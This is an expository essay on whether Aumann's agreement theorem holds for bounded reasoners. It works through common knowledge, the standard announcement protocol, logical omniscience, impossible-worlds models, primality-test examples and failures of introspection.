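# Can bounded reasoners come to agree? Aumann's theorem without logical omniscience

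## What does Aumann's theorem say, and what does it demand of the reasoners?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in epistemic game theory, which studies what players know and believe, including what they believe about one another. It concerns two people who started with the same probabilities and have since learned different things. Suppose that each one's current probability for some event is common knowledge: both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Then the two probabilities are equal. The theorem assumes that both people are Bayesians, who hold a probability for every event and revise it by conditioning on whatever they learn. It also assumes that they calculate perfectly. Real reasoners are bounded agents, with limited time, memory or computing power for working out what their information implies, and it is not obvious how much of the theorem applies to them.

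Aumann (1976) published the result in *Agreeing to Disagree* with some diffidence, because he thought the mathematics was trivial once one had the right framework. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that as students in 1977 they could neither believe the paper nor figure it out, and that their adviser Kenneth Arrow could not either. Both reactions make sense, because the proof takes a few lines but nearly all of the demanding assumptions are in the framework.

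### States, cells and common knowledge

A state is a description of one way things might be, complete at least for the question at hand. An event is a set of states. For instance, "it rains tomorrow" is the set of all states in which it rains tomorrow. Call the two agents Alice and Bob. Alice's partition divides the states into cells according to what she can observe, with each state in exactly one cell. She learns which cell contains the true state but cannot tell the states within it apart. Bob has his own partition.

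In *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2015), the computer scientist Aaronson gives a small example. A stranger is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the stranger's sex and Bob learns the stranger's age. If the stranger is an old woman, Alice's cell is {old woman, young woman} and Bob's is {old woman, old man}. Asked for the probability that the stranger is a woman, Alice answers 1 and Bob answers 1/2.

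The quarter that both of them gave to each possibility at the start is their common prior. In general the common prior is a single probability distribution p over the states, and it expresses the assumption that agents with the same information would hold the same probabilities. Aumann took the assumption from the economist John Harsanyi, who had argued that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, a claim that remains in dispute. An agent's posterior is her probability after she takes her private information into account. If P(ω) is Alice's cell at the state ω, her posterior for an event A is

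p(A ∩ P(ω)) / p(P(ω)),

that is, the share of her cell's prior probability that falls inside A.

Alice knows an event E when her whole cell lies inside E, since E then holds in every state she considers possible. She knows that Bob knows E when every cell of Bob's that overlaps her own lies inside E. For Alice to know that Bob knows that Alice knows E, every cell of Alice's that overlaps those cells of Bob's must also lie inside E, and so on. Geanakoplos (1992), in *Common Knowledge*, calls common knowledge the limit of a potentially infinite chain of reasoning. Aumann replaced the chain with a single set, which is built by starting at the true state and repeatedly adding every cell of either partition that overlaps the set, until it stops growing. The sets that can be built this way form a third partition, called the meet, which is the finest partition coarser than both Alice's and Bob's.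 An event is common knowledge exactly when it contains the cell of the meet in which the true state lies.

With the stranger, the zigzag from "old woman" reaches all four possibilities. Alice and Bob have both learned something, but they have no common knowledge that they didn't have before either of them looked.

### The theorem and its proof

Aumann proved that if Alice and Bob have a common prior, and at the true state it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for A is a and Bob's is b, then a = b.

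To prove the theorem, let M be the cell of the meet that contains the true state. Since Alice's posterior is common knowledge, it must equal a at every state in M. M is a union of non-overlapping cells of Alice's partition, C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ. Her posterior is a in each of them, so p(A ∩ Cⱼ) = a · p(Cⱼ). Adding these equations gives p(A ∩ M) = a · p(M). Bob's cells also divide up M, so the same argument gives p(A ∩ M) = b · p(M). Since p(M) is greater than zero, a = b. Informally, each agent's posterior is constant across M, so its average over M is that constant, and both averages equal the probability of A given M.

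Pawlowitsch (2020), in *Further Topics in Statistics*, illustrates the proof with six equally likely states, a to f. Agent 1's cells are {a, b}, {c, d}, {e} and {f}, agent 2's are {a, c}, {b, d} and {e, f}, the event is {b, c} and the true state is a. The relevant cell of the meet is {a, b, c, d}. Each agent's posterior is 1/2 in both of their cells within it, which equals the event's probability given the whole meet cell, since two of its four states belong to the event. If the agents had told each other their cells, both posteriors would have dropped to 0, because the only state common to {a, b} and {a, c} is a, which lies outside the event. The theorem establishes that the agents' posteriors are equal, but their combined evidence can still refute what they agree on.

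The theorem also requires the posteriors to be common knowledge, not merely known to both reasoners. Aumann gives a four-state example. Let the states w, x, y and z be equally likely, with Alice's cells {w, x} and {y, z}, Bob's cells {w, x, y} and {z}, the event {w, z} and the true state w. Alice's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's posterior, because both states in her cell put him in {w, x, y}. Bob knows Alice's posterior, because it would be 1/2 in either of her cells. They know each other's posteriors, yet the posteriors differ. The posteriors are not common knowledge, because Bob does not know that Alice knows his. He thinks the state might be y, and in y she would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1.

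### The standard protocol

The theorem describes only the end point. To show how two people might reach it, Aumann gives the example of a coin of unknown bias, with a uniform prior over the bias. Alice tosses it once in private and sees heads, so her probability for heads on the next toss is 2/3. Bob tosses it once and sees tails, so his is 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. Agreement is harder to reach if neither knows how many tosses the other has had. Three heads and a tail would also have given Alice 2/3, and one head and three tails would also have given Bob 1/3, so neither can tell how much evidence the other has. They may need to exchange revised probabilities, perhaps several times.

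In 1982 Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that such exchanges end in agreement whenever the two partitions are finite. Their procedure is the standard protocol: the agents take turns announcing their current posterior for the event, and say nothing about their evidence. When Alice announces a number, Bob considers what she would have announced in each state and discards the states in which she would have announced a different one. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis write the rule in their later paper as an intersection. If Q(ω) is Bob's cell and q(ω) is the number Alice would announce at ω, his new cell is

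Q(ω) ∩ {ω′ : q(ω′) = q(ω)}.

Alice treats Bob's announcements in the same way.

Aaronson explains that the process must stop because, while the agents still differ, some announcement must split a cell in one agent's partition, perfect Bayesians never forget, and a finite set allows only finitely many splits. If Alice's announcement splits none of Bob's cells, her posterior is constant across each of them. It is also constant across each of her own cells, so it is constant across every cell of the meet and is therefore common knowledge. If Bob's reply then splits none of Alice's cells, his posterior is common knowledge too, and by Aumann's theorem the two posteriors are equal.

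An example with nine equally likely states illustrates the protocol. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1. Alice begins with a posterior of 1/3, since one of the three states in her cell containing state 1 belongs to the event. Bob begins with 1/2, since two of the four states in his do.

| Announcement | What it rules out | States still publicly possible |
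|---|---|---|
| Alice: 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob: 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice: 1/3 | 4, where she would now have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob: 1/3 | nothing further | 1 to 3 |

When Alice repeats 1/3, Bob can rule out state 4. If the state were 4, she would have begun in the cell {4, 5, 6} and ruled out 5 and 6 after hearing Bob's 1/2. She would then have been certain of state 4, and therefore of the event. Ruling out 4 lowers Bob's posterior from 1/2 to 1/3.

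Neither agent learns anything about the state from the first two announcements. Alice can tell from the start that Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so she knows that his posterior is 1/2. Bob can tell that Alice's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and her posterior is 1/3 in both. The same thing happens in Aumann's four-state example. But the announcements do change what Alice would know if the state were 4, and Bob uses this when he hears her number a second time.

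Two reasoners' probabilities can cross before they agree. In a lecture from the course *Logic and Artificial Intelligence* (2011), Pacuit describes two scientists with a common prior who run different experiments and email each other their probabilities for the same event. They start at 12/14 and 15/21, or about 0.86 and 0.71. After one exchange they are at 7/9 and 15/17, or about 0.78 and 0.88, so the scientist who had the lower figure now has the higher one. After another exchange both are at 7/9.

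The posterior that perfect reasoners agree on can also depend on who speaks first, even if what each has seen stays the same. Pawlowitsch adapts an example of Polemarchakis's with eleven equally likely states, a to k. Agent 1's cells are {a, b, c, d, e, f} and {g, h, i, j, k}; agent 2's are {a, b, g, h}, {c, d, i, j} and {e, f, k}. The event is {a, b, i, j, k} and the true state is a. If agent 1 speaks first, agent 1 announces 1/3, which eliminates g to k. Agent 2 is left with {a, b} and becomes certain of the event, and both finish at 1. If agent 2 speaks first, agent 2 announces 1/2, which eliminates only e, f and k. Agent 1's posterior is now 1/2 and would also be 1/2 in the other cell, so the reply carries no information and both finish at 1/2.

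Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that almost any finite transcript could be the opening of a dialogue between perfect Bayesians, except that when either speaker announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. They construct a case in which both parties keep announcing 1/4, for four announcements in all, and then move together to 3/4. Their earlier work had already shown that two agents can each repeat a different number for any number of rounds before they suddenly agree. An outsider who sees only the numbers, and does not know the prior or the partitions, therefore cannot tell whether a long and stubborn exchange reflects slow but faultless inference or a failure to infer.

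### Where unlimited reasoning enters

Aumann's theorem requires agents to be logically omniscient, meaning that they know every logical truth and every logical consequence of what they know. The statement of the theorem does not mention computing power, and Aumann does not list logical omniscience among his assumptions, but it follows from modeling knowledge with partitions of ordinary possible states. Pawlowitsch points out that an agent who learns that the true state lies in {c, d, i, j} also knows every larger event that contains this set, such as {a, c, d, e, i, j}. In this framework, larger events are logical consequences of the smaller ones they contain, so Alice knows whatever follows from something she knows, however long the derivation. A truth of logic or mathematics holds in every state, so the corresponding event contains every cell of both agents' partitions, and both agents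 know it whatever they have observed.

The agents' omniscience is also common knowledge. Each theorem is true in every state, so the event that it holds contains every cell of the meet. Alice therefore knows that Bob knows each theorem, Bob knows that she knows this, and so on. This is a much stronger assumption than that both agents are good at logic. The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* devotes a chapter to this common knowledge of tautologies and its bearing on Aumann's theorem.

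To compute the meet or interpret an announcement, Bob also needs to know Alice's whole partition. This includes what she would have learned in states that did not occur, as well as what she learned in the true one. Aumann argues that assuming this knowledge loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in that state, so anyone who knows what the states are knows both partitions. This seems right as a point about modelling. But an agent who has to do the reasoning must then hold a list of states covering every way the other person might have come to learn anything relevant, and a prior over that list.

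The agents also have to compute their conditional probabilities. Each posterior is a ratio of two sums over states. With nine states, anybody can do the sums in their head. With a hundred independent yes-or-no facts, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, more than 10³⁰, and an agent who adds up the prior over a cell one state at a time cannot finish in any realistic time. Shortcuts exist for priors with convenient structure, but the theorem applies to any prior and assumes the agents have the exact answer. Aaronson recalls that when he first met these results, he expected them to fail under realistic limits on time and computing power. He later proved that the number of messages, at least, is no obstacle to approximate agreement.

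Interpreting announcements takes the most work, because the listener has to reason about what the speaker would have said in other states. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis note that a Bayesian dialogue includes the opinions the speakers would have expressed in every possible state, although a listener hears only those expressed in the actual state. To learn anything from Alice's second 1/3 in the nine-state example, Bob has to work out what she would have announced in state 4. That depends on what she would have concluded from his 1/2, which depends on what he would have announced in states 5 and 6. Each further round adds another layer of this reasoning, and Bob must also be sure that Alice has done the corresponding work.

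A single missed inference can lead a reasoner to rule out the true state, even though the two reasoners end up agreeing. Suppose the true state in the nine-state example is now 4, so that the event {3, 4} has occurred. Alice, in {4, 5, 6}, announces 1/3, and Bob, in {1, 2, 3, 4}, announces 1/2. Alice should now conclude that the state is 4 and announce 1. If she misses the inference and repeats 1/3, Bob, who takes her for a perfect reasoner, rules out state 4 and announces 1/3. They agree, and their announcements are the same as in the original example.

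Aumann suggested that people who respect each other's opinions may still disagree because they ascribe to each other "errors in calculating posteriors". He meant systematic biases of the sort the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described, not slips of arithmetic. His framework cannot express the distinction between disagreement from different information and disagreement from different calculation. Two agents disagree from different information when they have observed different things and each has drawn the right conclusion from what it observed. The numbers they announce are then evidence about what they saw, and the standard protocol works by extracting that information. They disagree from different calculation when they have the same information and the same prior, but one of them has worked out more of what follows, or has worked it out wrongly.

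Suppose Alice and Bob look at the same odd 200-digit number and ask whether it is prime. Alice has no time to test it, but she recalls that roughly one in 230 odd numbers of that size is prime and gives that as her probability. Bob runs a conclusive test and answers 1. Both have the same evidence. In Aumann's framework, the number is prime in every state or in none, so both agents must have the same posterior, either 1 or 0, and Alice's answer is impossible.

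## How can we model an agent that does not know what follows from its beliefs?

Alice's answer of one in 230 is sensible, yet it breaks the rules of probability. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, attribute the conflict to a basic law: if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. In logic, A implies B if A is never true without B. So if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, and a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Applying the law only after the agent has proved the implication would leave open what probability she should hold before then, and a bounded agent may never reach the proof.

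In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to model an agent who misses some consequences of her beliefs. They start from the standard definition, on which an agent knows whatever is true in every world she considers possible. Worlds are what Aumann calls states. The simplest alternative is to list the statements the agent knows in each world. Such a list can describe any agent, but it doesn't help work out what a given agent would know.

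### Awareness and algorithmic knowledge

In Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern's 1988 awareness model, every world is still logically possible, but each comes with a set of statements the agent is aware of. She knows a statement only if she is aware of it and it is true in all the worlds she considers possible. Economists mostly use a version in which the agent lacks some basic concept and is unaware of exactly the statements that involve it. Some economists have asked whether such agents can agree to disagree.

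The awareness model works better for an agent who lacks a concept than for one who cannot work out whether a number is prime. Halpern and Pucella observe that an outsider who knows that the number is prime could describe Alice with a single world, in which it is prime and she is not aware that it is. In this description, she does not know that the number is prime because she cannot compute it, but she also does not consider it possible that the number is composite, and the probability that it is prime is still 1. The model gives any two logically equivalent statements the same probability, even if the agent cannot see that they are equivalent.

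Algorithmic knowledge, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed in 1994, gives the agent a procedure that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the statement when the answer is "Yes". This works well when someone can write the procedure down. In computer security, for example, the standard model of an eavesdropper assumes that she can take apart any message she intercepts and decrypt it if she has the key, but can't break the encryption any other way, so a simple search can determine what she knows. With primality, though, "Alice knows that the number is prime" would have to mean that she knows it by some particular test. The answer "?" also doesn't express a degree of belief, since it is the same whether Alice thinks the number is almost certainly composite or is evenly undecided.

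### Impossible worlds

An impossible world is a state that an agent treats as possible although it contains a logical or mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Hintikka defended the idea in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975). He had advocated the possible-worlds analysis of knowledge since 1962, and critics objected that it committed him to assuming logical omniscience. Hintikka agreed that this assumption was obviously mistaken, and impossible worlds let him keep the analysis without it.

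In Halpern and Pucella's version, each impossible world has a list of the statements that are true there, and the list doesn't have to obey any logic. It can contain both a statement and its negation, or neither. The agent knows whatever is true in all the worlds she considers possible, including the impossible ones. Alice can now consider possible both a world where the number is prime and one where it is composite. One of them is impossible, but she can't tell which, and she can give each a probability.

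Without probabilities, all four models can represent any set of known statements, provided that the agent may consider no world possible. A probability distribution needs at least one world, and Halpern and Pucella show that the awareness and impossible-worlds models are then no longer equally expressive. In an impossible-worlds model, logically equivalent statements can have different probabilities, and the probabilities of a statement and its negation need not add up to 1. The only remaining constraint is that each statement's probability lies between 0 and 1. To model a reasonable agent, a modeller must therefore impose some logical constraints by choosing which impossible worlds to admit.

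### Learning that one statement implies another

Garber's 1983 paper *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* gives one way to model an agent that can learn what follows from its beliefs. Garber was answering a puzzle from Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein argued for his theory of gravity from an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. On a Bayesian account, the anomaly could not have raised Einstein's confidence in the theory, because he already gave it probability 1 and conditioning on it would change nothing. Garber replied that Einstein had learned that his theory implied the anomaly. A logically omniscient Einstein would have known this as soon as he formulated the theory.

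Garber defines probabilities over a small language that contains only the statements relevant to the problem. If h is the hypothesis and e the evidence, "h implies e" goes in as another basic statement, and the model ignores its internal structure. A state is any assignment of true or false to the basic statements. An agent is coherent if no series of bets that she would accept loses her money in every state. Since "h implies e" is false in some of these states, she can coherently give it a probability below 1. States that assign it the wrong truth value are in effect impossible worlds. To make the new statement behave like an implication, Garber requires that

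P(h and e and "h implies e") = P(h and "h implies e"),

so an agent who is certain of h and of the implication is also certain of e. He proves that an agent can satisfy this and remain uncertain about almost every implication.

In his numerical example, the agent is certain of e and gives h a probability of 0.4. She gives 0.3 to h being true and implying e, 0.1 to h being true but not implying e, 0.1 to h being false but implying e, and 0.5 to h being false and not implying e. When she learns that h implies e, her probability for h rises from 0.4 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. It rises because she thought the implication was more likely if h was true (0.75) than if h was false (about 0.17).

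The statistician I. J. Good suggested that an agent who notices a new logical fact should adjust her probabilities until they are coherent again. Garber objects that she could do this in many ways, some raising her probability for h and others lowering it, whereas conditioning gives a single answer. This matters for agreement because Bob can learn from Alice's number only if he can work out what each possible discovery would have led her to announce. Philosophers still argue about the Einstein puzzle, and *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* criticises two later solutions in Garber's style as "either unsound or under-motivated". For the agreement question, we need only the idea that an agent can condition on a logical discovery.

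Garber's agent still knows every tautology of the small language. But his requirement does not ensure she recognizes that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Garber could require this too, though he concedes that each added requirement leaves the agent less freedom and brings her closer to logical omniscience.

### Aumann's proof with impossible worlds

*Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson 2004) claims in a single sentence, citing Hintikka and Garber, that agreement results still hold without logical omniscience if we use impossible worlds. Aumann's proof needs a set of states, a partition for each agent, and a prior that adds up over non-overlapping cells, and it averages each agent's posterior over a cell of the meet. No step depends on whether the worlds are logically possible, so the event can be the set of worlds, possible or impossible, in which a given number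 is prime. Halpern and Pucella note that the probabilities of the worlds still add up to 1, and that only the truth of statements within those worlds may break the usual rules of logic.

Arithmetical falsehoods can hold in some worlds, but what Alice and Bob have observed must be definite in every world. Each world must lie in exactly one of Alice's cells and exactly one of Bob's, because the proof relies on these partitions. The agreement also covers less than it does in Aumann's framework, where "the number is prime" and "the number has no prime factor up to its square root" are the same event for any number above 1. With impossible worlds they can be different events, so two agents with common knowledge of their probabilities for one of these statements can still assign different probabilities to the other.

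### A primality test as evidence

Suppose Alice and Bob each give a large odd number a 1% chance of being prime, roughly the share of primes among 87-digit odd numbers. Each privately runs a randomised test on it once. Primes always pass the test, and composites pass with probability 1/4, independently each time. *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (Gaifman, 2004) cites randomised primality tests by Michael Rabin and by Robert Solovay and Volker Strassen. The common prior covers five worlds.

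| The number | Alice's test | Bob's test | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime | Pass | Pass | 1.00% |
| Composite | Pass | Pass | 6.19% |
| Composite | Pass | Fail | 18.56% |
| Composite | Fail | Pass | 18.56% |
| Composite | Fail | Fail | 55.69% |

If the number is composite, the first row is an impossible world. If it is prime, the other four are.

Both tests come up as passes. Alice can rule out the last two rows, and her posterior is

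0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/4) ≈ 3.9%.

Bob's is the same. They write their numbers down and reveal them together. An agent whose test had failed would have written 0, so each 3.9% reveals a pass. Only the first two rows are left, and both agents move to

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/16) ≈ 13.9%.

Alice and Bob announced the same number, and both then changed their minds. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because their posteriors were equal at the start but not common knowledge. Alice could not rule out that Bob's test had failed. If they had taken turns, as in the standard protocol, Bob would have announced 13.9% immediately after hearing Alice's 3.9%.

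Alice's evidence came from a calculation, and the protocol passed it on just as it would have passed on an observation. Horvitz and Klein, in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, similarly treat calculation as evidence when they update the probability of a mathematical claim before an automated theorem prover has finished its proof. The agents can still agree on something badly wrong. One composite in sixteen passes both tests, and in that case Alice and Bob would agree on a probability of 13.9% for a statement to which a logically omniscient agent would assign 0.

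### The prior over impossible worlds

Most of the modelling in this example consists of building the table, which requires deciding which worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella admit that the choice is not always clear. For an agent who cares about k numbers, they suggest one world for each way of labelling the numbers prime or composite. That makes 2ᵏ worlds, all but one of them impossible. With a hundred numbers there are 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, which is again too many to add up one at a time.

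The agent could strike out the worlds that a simple test shows to be impossible. Halpern and Pucella give the example of a test that can show that 3 is prime but can't determine whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. But an agent with more computing power can strike out more worlds, so Alice and Bob could be left with different sets, and Aumann's theorem requires them to start from the same one. We would have to treat the test results as private information too, and extend the prior to cover them. Consistency is also still hard to check in a model with impossible worlds. Halpern and Pucella prove that deciding whether a statement about an agent's knowledge and probabilities can be true in such a model is NP-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving NP-complete problems.

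Alice and Bob must also share the prior. Harsanyi's argument for a common prior applies only to people with the same information. If every calculation counts as information, the prior has to be what an agent would believe before doing any calculation, and it is hard to say what that would be. Even the 1% in the example comes from a theorem about how primes become rarer among large numbers. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, models fair bets on unproven mathematical statements and comments that "semi-rigorous" proofs, which establish a statement only with high probability, would involve inherent subjectivity.

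Suppose instead that Bob believes half of all composites pass the test half the time and the other half never pass. A randomly chosen composite still passes with probability 1/4, so one pass raises Bob's probability that the number is prime to 3.9%, the same as Alice's. But Bob now thinks the number is more likely to be one of the composites that often pass, so a second pass raises his probability less than hers. After the announcements, his probability is 7.5% and hers is 13.9%, although they have the same two test results. Their first announcements were the same, so they didn't reveal that the priors differed. In a real test, arithmetic determines each composite's pass rate, so agents who don't know the rate need a prior over it.

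Agents who share a prior can still disagree if they don't know that they share it. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* points out that the usual argument for a common prior supports the claim that rational agents update on it, but not the claim that they know what it is. Bob can't interpret Alice's 3.9% unless he knows what prior she started from.

Finally, the agents have to condition on what they learn, which leads to a regress. Suppose Alice hasn't finished dividing 0.01 by 0.2575. If we treat unfinished calculations as unknown facts, we should add worlds in which the answer is some other number and give her a prior over them. Her posterior in the larger model is another ratio, which takes more work to compute than the one she hasn't finished. We can add further worlds for that ratio, but at every level the model assumes she has computed her posterior exactly. So although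 she can now be uncertain about arithmetic, she still knows everything that follows from her own prior.

The same difficulty arises when an agent learns by listening to someone. *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* presents a result, which the paper labels both a theorem and a conjecture, about a Bayesian who hears a series of remarks from a speaker. She cannot have a rich range of hypotheses, believe that the speaker is honest, and keep her beliefs minimally consistent all at once. Minimal consistency only rules out outright contradiction between a statement and its negation, so the problem arises under a much weaker requirement than logical omniscience.

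### Replies to the regress

Garber would say that the objection asks too much of the model. He thinks of the Bayesian framework as a hand-held calculator, into which a scientist enters only the statements that matter to the problem at hand, rather than as a scientific robot with a probability for every statement in an ideal language of science. Hintikka also thought "world" too grand a word for the scenarios in his analysis, and called the usage "a symptom of intellectual megalomania", a remark that appears in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*. For Alice and Bob, five rows and two divisions are enough. This approach seems right for a conversation in which both sides know which calculations the other might have done. It helps less when Alice might have done any of a thousand calculations, because Bob then needs a row for every combination of results.

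Aumann's original theorem already assumes a prior over every way in which the agents might have learned something, so a defender could also argue that adding impossible worlds only extends that assumption. This is a fair defence of the theorem as an ideal, but it doesn't make the theorem apply to an agent who couldn't form even the original prior.

Cowen and Hanson's idea of a "rational core" is more promising. They compare a person to a company with irrational employees and a truth-seeking chief executive, who treats what the employees tell her as data and corrects for their biases. A bounded agent could likewise treat her own calculations as reports from an unreliable subordinate. The regress remains, because the core still has to compute a posterior from the reports, but its job can be much smaller than the subordinate's. In the primality example, running the test means doing arithmetic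 with 87-digit numbers, while judging the result takes one division. The reply works when assessing a calculation is much easier than carrying it out, which is not guaranteed in general.

Other authors weaken the demand for coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that under the usual betting standard, anyone who knows a logical fact that an agent doesn't can offer her bets on which she is certain to lose. Their logical inductors, which are algorithms that assign probabilities to logical sentences, only have to ensure that no efficient betting strategy can exploit them without limit. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents who want to be Bayesians but lack the computing power. He requires only that they agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily computed consistency constraints.

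## Does the theorem survive faulty introspection, unknown theorems and imperfect common knowledge?

Impossible worlds change which states Alice and Bob divide up, but each agent still needs a partition. Partitions bring assumptions of their own about how well an agent knows her own mind. Let P(ω) be the set of states that Alice considers possible when the true state is ω. These sets form a partition exactly when her knowledge has three properties:

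- **Truth:** whatever she knows is true. The state ω always belongs to P(ω).
- **Positive introspection:** if she knows something, she knows that she knows it. If ω′ belongs to P(ω), then P(ω′) lies inside P(ω).
- **Negative introspection:** if she doesn't know something, she knows that she doesn't. If ω′ belongs to P(ω), then P(ω) lies inside P(ω′).

Bounded agents can easily lack either kind of introspection. In *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, Lederman observes that most people don't know at what odds they would bet on an election, and that finding out may take more effort than it is worth. Negative introspection is especially doubtful for an agent that runs on an algorithm. Suppose that a computer could in principle list everything the agent is certain of, and that the list includes the theorems of arithmetic. Lederman cites a proof that if such an agent also has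 negative introspection, she is certain of a contradiction.

### An agent who ignores silence

Suppose three states are equally likely. An alarm rings only in state 2, so Alice knows the state when she hears it. In state 1 she sees evidence that rules out state 3, and in state 3 she sees evidence that rules out state 1. The alarm is silent in both cases, which should also rule out state 2, but she doesn't make that inference. She therefore considers {1, 2} possible in state 1, {2} in state 2 and {2, 3} in state 3. Lederman uses this pattern.

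Alice's knowledge satisfies truth and positive introspection but not negative introspection. In state 1, she doesn't know that the state is 2. But she can't rule out state 2, where she would know it, so she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.

Aumann's proof adds up probabilities over non-overlapping cells, and these sets overlap. We can still count every state exactly once by adding {1, 2} to {2, 3} and subtracting {2}. If Alice's posterior for an event A is a in every state, then

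p(A) = a · p({1, 2}) + a · p({2, 3}) − a · p({2}) = a.

Her posterior again equals the probability of A given the whole set. If Bob's posterior is also constant and his sets allow the same kind of sum, the two agree.

Lederman, adapting a proof by Geanakoplos, shows that suitable weights exist for any finite set of states if the agent has truth and positive introspection. The agreement theorem therefore doesn't need negative introspection. Lederman credits this result to Michael Bacharach (1985) and Dov Samet (1990). *Logic of Awareness and Belief with Its Application to Economic Behavior* (Matsuhisa and Usami, 1999) describes Bacharach's model as having negative introspection as well as the other two properties, which would leave the credit with Samet. Samet later showed that truth and positive introspection are not enough when there are infinitely many states.

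Alice can still make bad decisions with these beliefs. Lederman describes a game in which an agent with the same three sets in effect chooses between two options. The first pays 3 in state 2 and nothing otherwise, and the second pays 2 in states 1 and 3 and nothing in state 2. In states 1 and 3 she gives state 2 a probability of 1/2, so she prefers the first option. She also prefers it in state 2. She therefore always chooses the first option and earns 1 on average, although always choosing the second would earn her 4/3.

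### Geanakoplos's claim and its repair

Geanakoplos claimed in 1989 that truth and a property he called balancedness were enough for agreement, but Lederman found a counterexample with five equally likely states. An event is self-evident to an agent if she knows it whenever it occurs. Balancedness requires that, for every self-evident event, some weighted sum of the agent's sets gives each state in the event a total weight of one and every other state a total weight of zero.

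| True state | Alice considers possible | Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | 4 and 5 | 4 and 5 |
| 5 | all five | 4 and 5 |

In each of states 1, 2 and 3, Alice's posterior for the event {1, 3} is 1/2 and Bob's is 2/3. Whenever one of these states is true, both agents know that one of them is, so their posteriors are common knowledge even though they differ. Alice lacks positive introspection. In state 3 she knows that the state is not 1, but she considers state 2 possible, and in state 2 she would not know this.

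Alice still meets Geanakoplos's condition, because subtracting {4, 5} from the full set of five leaves {1, 2, 3}. But she has those two sets only in states 4 and 5, so we can't use them to learn anything about her posteriors in states 1, 2 and 3. Lederman's repair, local balancedness, allows only the sets that she could have inside the event in question. Here those are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, which together count state 2 twice. We can't correct this by subtracting {2}, as we could in the alarm example, because Alice never has that set here.

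Local balancedness is enough for agreement, even with infinitely many states and some kinds of false belief. In his dissertation, *Uncommon Knowledge*, which contains the result, Lederman calls the correction "mathematically trivial". He thinks such results are best understood negatively, as showing how much the standard theorems depend on introspection. The theorem survives in the finite case if bounded agents overlook their own ignorance, but it can fail if they don't know what they know.

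### False beliefs

In *How We Can Agree to Disagree*, Collins drops the assumption that beliefs are true but keeps positive and negative introspection. Suppose there are three equally likely states. Alice considers all of them possible, while Bob rules out state 3 whatever the true state is. For the event {3}, Alice's posterior is 1/3 and Bob's is 0. These posteriors are common belief, the counterpart of common knowledge for beliefs that may be false. Collins calls state 3 a blindspot for Bob, because if it is the true state, Bob is certain that it isn't. Lederman's theorem doesn't apply, since no weighting of Bob's sets can count a state that he never considers possible.

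Collins proves that common belief in the posteriors makes them equal if the common prior gives zero probability to both agents' blindspots. But he argues that this requirement is unreasonable because, although Bob may have to give his own blindspots zero probability, Alice has no reason to rule out in advance that Bob will make a mistake. Collins concludes that agents who think about one another's possible errors can't have equal priors, and that the theorem, though valid, has no interesting application to them.

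One reply is that agents should condition on how things seem to them, since they can't be wrong about that. Collins, who recalls Geanakoplos suggesting this in conversation, answers that it is hard to get from appearances to beliefs about the world. The reply works better for calculations. In the primality example, Alice conditions on the test having returned a pass, which is true even if the number is composite. Her posterior may mislead her, but she hasn't ruled out the true state. She still has to treat calculations as fallible, including the ones she uses to update.

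### Theorems that only one agent has thought of

An agent may also miss a conclusion because a relevant idea has never crossed her mind. Galanis (2011), in *Unawareness of Theorems*, uses the example of Sherlock Holmes and Dr Watson, who want to know whether an intruder entered a stable. The dog did not bark, and Holmes knows the "theorem" that no barking implies no intruder. Watson has not thought about the dog at all. The common prior covers three possibilities:

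| Did the dog bark? | Was there an intruder? | Prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | 1/4 |
| No | No | 1/4 |

Holmes is certain that there was no intruder. Watson can distinguish only "intruder" and "no intruder", and gives each a probability of 1/2. He thinks Holmes does too, because he can't think of any way Holmes could have found out.

Galanis gives each level of awareness its own set of states, and the states at lower levels settle fewer questions. Under his property "Awareness Leads to Knowledge", whatever an agent knows according to a poorer set of states, he also knows according to a richer one, and perhaps more. The extra knowledge can be about events that are expressible in both sets. For example, Holmes knows whether there was an intruder according to his own states, but not according to Watson's.

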